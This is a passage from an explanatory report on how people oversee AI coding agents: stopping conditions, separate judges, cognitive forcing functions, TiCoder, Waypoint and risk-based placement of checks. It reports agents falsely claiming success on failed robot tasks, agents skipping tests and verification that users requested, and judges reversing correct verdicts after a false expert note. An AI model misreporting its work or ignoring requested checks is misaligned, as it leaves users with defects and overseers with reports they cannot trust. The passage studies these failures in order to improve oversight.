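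*Done, But Still Working* (2026) shows how often a plausible condition can be wrong. The researchers replayed recorded coding runs and found 414 in which the agent's tests passed after it had changed the code. In 125 of them, or 30 percent, the code failed the benchmark's own tests when the agent's tests first passed. Continuing rarely fixed the code. Only 3 of those 125 runs ended with correct code, while 11 of the 289 runs that were correct at that point ended with broken code. Passing tests were therefore a reasonable signal to stop, but they did not reliably show that the code was correct.

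Continuing also takes time. In *Termination Lag* (2026), a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps in successful runs came after the agent first produced a correct fix. The agents spent most of these steps verifying and exploring, and their later edits sometimes broke the fix.

The best evidence for a separate judge comes from *RUIBench* (2026), in which Claude Code and Codex controlled robot arms. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9 percent. The researchers gave a fresh model the final camera images that the agent had already received, and it recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's.

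The judge of Codex's claims used the same model as Codex, so the agent had the ability to recognize the failure. However, these rates cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the judge was so strict that it would also reject true ones. The judge could also see the result in the images, whereas the /goal evaluator may see little more than the agent's own account.

Even judges that can investigate for themselves are not fully independent. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false note from a supposed expert led such judges to reverse up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts.

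Anthropic's documentation gives no error rate for the /goal evaluator. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that this kind of loop works best for tasks with a verifiable end state, such as migrations, and that people should decide when a task needs design judgement.

### Making users think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time.

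Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs instead required participants to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers first analysed these designs as one group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

The forcing designs reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice immediately made the same choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those with a forcing design. The forcing designs also raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, but people without any AI found it 49 percent of the time.

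Overall accuracy was 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without, which was not a significant improvement. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that people who followed bad advice less often also followed good advice less often.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but not significantly so. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole answer right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without. Other participants did so 6 percent of the time with forcing and 3 percent without, which was not a significant difference. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace.

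A newer test with generative AI was less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

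The assumptions exercise led to significantly less overreliance than the "what if" exercise but not significantly less than no exercise, although the abstract describes it as the most effective at reducing overreliance. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were about half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise. The experiment therefore does not show that prompting people to question a plan helps them find its errors.

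### Making the evidence quicker to judge

Another approach is to ask users a question they can answer quickly. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example called TiCoder. It generates several versions of a program along with possible tests, then asks the user whether a test shows the right behaviour. In the web shop, it might ask, "A customer has used this code before. Should a new order get the discount?" The user answers yes or no, and TiCoder discards the versions that don't match the answer.

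TiCoder asks first about tests that divide the remaining versions most evenly. If x versions pass a test and y fail it, the test's score is

min(x, y) / max(x, y).

With ten versions, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1 and eliminates five whatever the user answers. A test that nine pass and one fails scores about 0.11 and may eliminate only one. The method is weakest when the model repeats the same misreading in all ten versions, because a test that would expose the misreading scores 0 and TiCoder leaves that test until last.

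In a study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly and reported less mental effort. In a larger test, the share of correct programs rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the questions were answered by a program that consulted the correct solution. Real users sometimes don't know the answer or get it wrong. The models are also old now.

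*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole plans. Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which they propose a plan and wait for approval before editing code. *WAYPOINT* turns the plan into a document that sets out the agent's assumptions and the evidence for them, its main decisions, and the checks each stage must pass. Users can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a check. The agent revises the plan and starts work only after the user accepts it.

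Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without further help.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Users' requests in the accepted plan that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
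| Mean time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Mean time to implement it | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Mean cost of implementation | $3.29 | $4.15 |

In ordinary plan mode, agents did not follow seven requests, six of which concerned tests, final verification or working in small steps. This fits the pull toward completion, because the agents wrote the program but skipped the work that would have checked it. The numbers are small, though, and users asked for different things in the two conditions.

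The study does not show that Waypoint reduces defects. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 made without any plan. The tests were not very sensitive. One implementation passed them even though it lacked the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, although they did not score significantly better on a quiz testing their understanding of the code and the plan. Their greater confidence may still have been reasonable, because the plans contained more checks.

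The extra 9.8 minutes of planning can still be worthwhile. If an escaped defect takes up 600 minutes, as in the earlier example, Waypoint only has to reduce the chance of one by about 1.6 percentage points to make up for the added time. But if the worst likely mistake takes five minutes to fix, the extra planning takes longer than any fix it is likely to prevent.

### Where to put the checks

The main objection to all these remedies is that extra steps take time and then become routine. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Jarmak warns that a forcing function may improve average results in an experiment but lead experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. Sessions in the forcing experiments lasted from about 15 minutes to an hour, too short to show whether the benefit lasts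 through months of use.

Checking only where a mistake would matter most is better than adding a check to every task. A check is more valuable when the stakes are high or the action is hard to reverse, because a defect would do more harm. It is also more valuable when existing tests do not cover the change, because a defect is more likely to go unnoticed.

In an example with invented figures, an agent completes 100 tasks. Eighty are minor, and each has a 2 percent chance of a silent defect that would later take 20 minutes to deal with. The other 20 are major, and each has a 10 percent chance of a silent defect that would later take 600 minutes. A check takes 5 minutes and catches 60 percent of defects.

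| Policy | Minutes spent checking | Minutes saved later | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every task | 500 | 739 | 239 |
| Check every task, but catch only 30 percent because checking has become routine | 500 | 370 | −130 |
| Check only the major tasks | 100 | 720 | 620 |

Even if the user mistook five of the major tasks for minor ones and did not check them, the net gain would be 465 minutes. Selective checking might also keep the user more alert, because people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Of the major tasks, 10 percent contain a defect, compared with 3.6 percent of all tasks.

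*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested parts of this idea. In the study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Most tasks contained a planted error. In one condition, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, they checked along the way, at points set by a formula that weighed the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the steps after it.

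The intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. They cut task time by about 29 percent when the error came early but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Early errors take longer to fix because the agent has to redo everything built on them.

The benefit would probably be smaller with a better agent. The formula used an 87.5 percent chance of getting each shopping step right, so all eight would be right only about a third of the time. At 99 percent per step, all eight would be right 92 percent of the time, and most checks would find no errors.

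*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checks that need no user. At chosen steps, a coding agent generated several possible actions and a model picked the best. Checking every step solved 76.0 percent of 500 tasks at 2.32 times the normal cost. Checking only when the agent was closing out its work, which was 4 percent of steps, solved 76.6 percent at 1.29 times the normal cost. Checks at regular intervals did not provide the same benefit. The selective checks were cheaper, but the 0.6-point difference is only three tasks, too few to show that they were more accurate.

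Neither experiment placed checks according to how much harm a mistake could do. Zhou and colleagues counted only time, and they leave other costs, as well as compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, to future research. *FACT*, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, aims to work out when AI systems should slow a conversation down in high-stakes situations. According to its description, which gives GPT-4 as an example of a large model, no existing system can do this.

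No published experiment appears to have placed users' checks according to stakes, reversibility and test coverage and then measured which defects got through. In Yan's experiment, seeing fewer permission prompts did not make people more careful, which is some evidence that reducing the number of checks does not by itself improve them. Researchers could test placement fairly by giving two groups the same number of checks, placed by risk for one group and at random for the other.

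Someone also has to decide which tasks are risky. An agent that has misread a request may describe its change as harmless, and a hurried user may believe it. Fixed rules are cruder but harder to bypass with a mistaken assurance. Before anyone is eager to finish a particular task, a team can require a colleague's approval for every change to payment code or turn on deletion protection for a live database.
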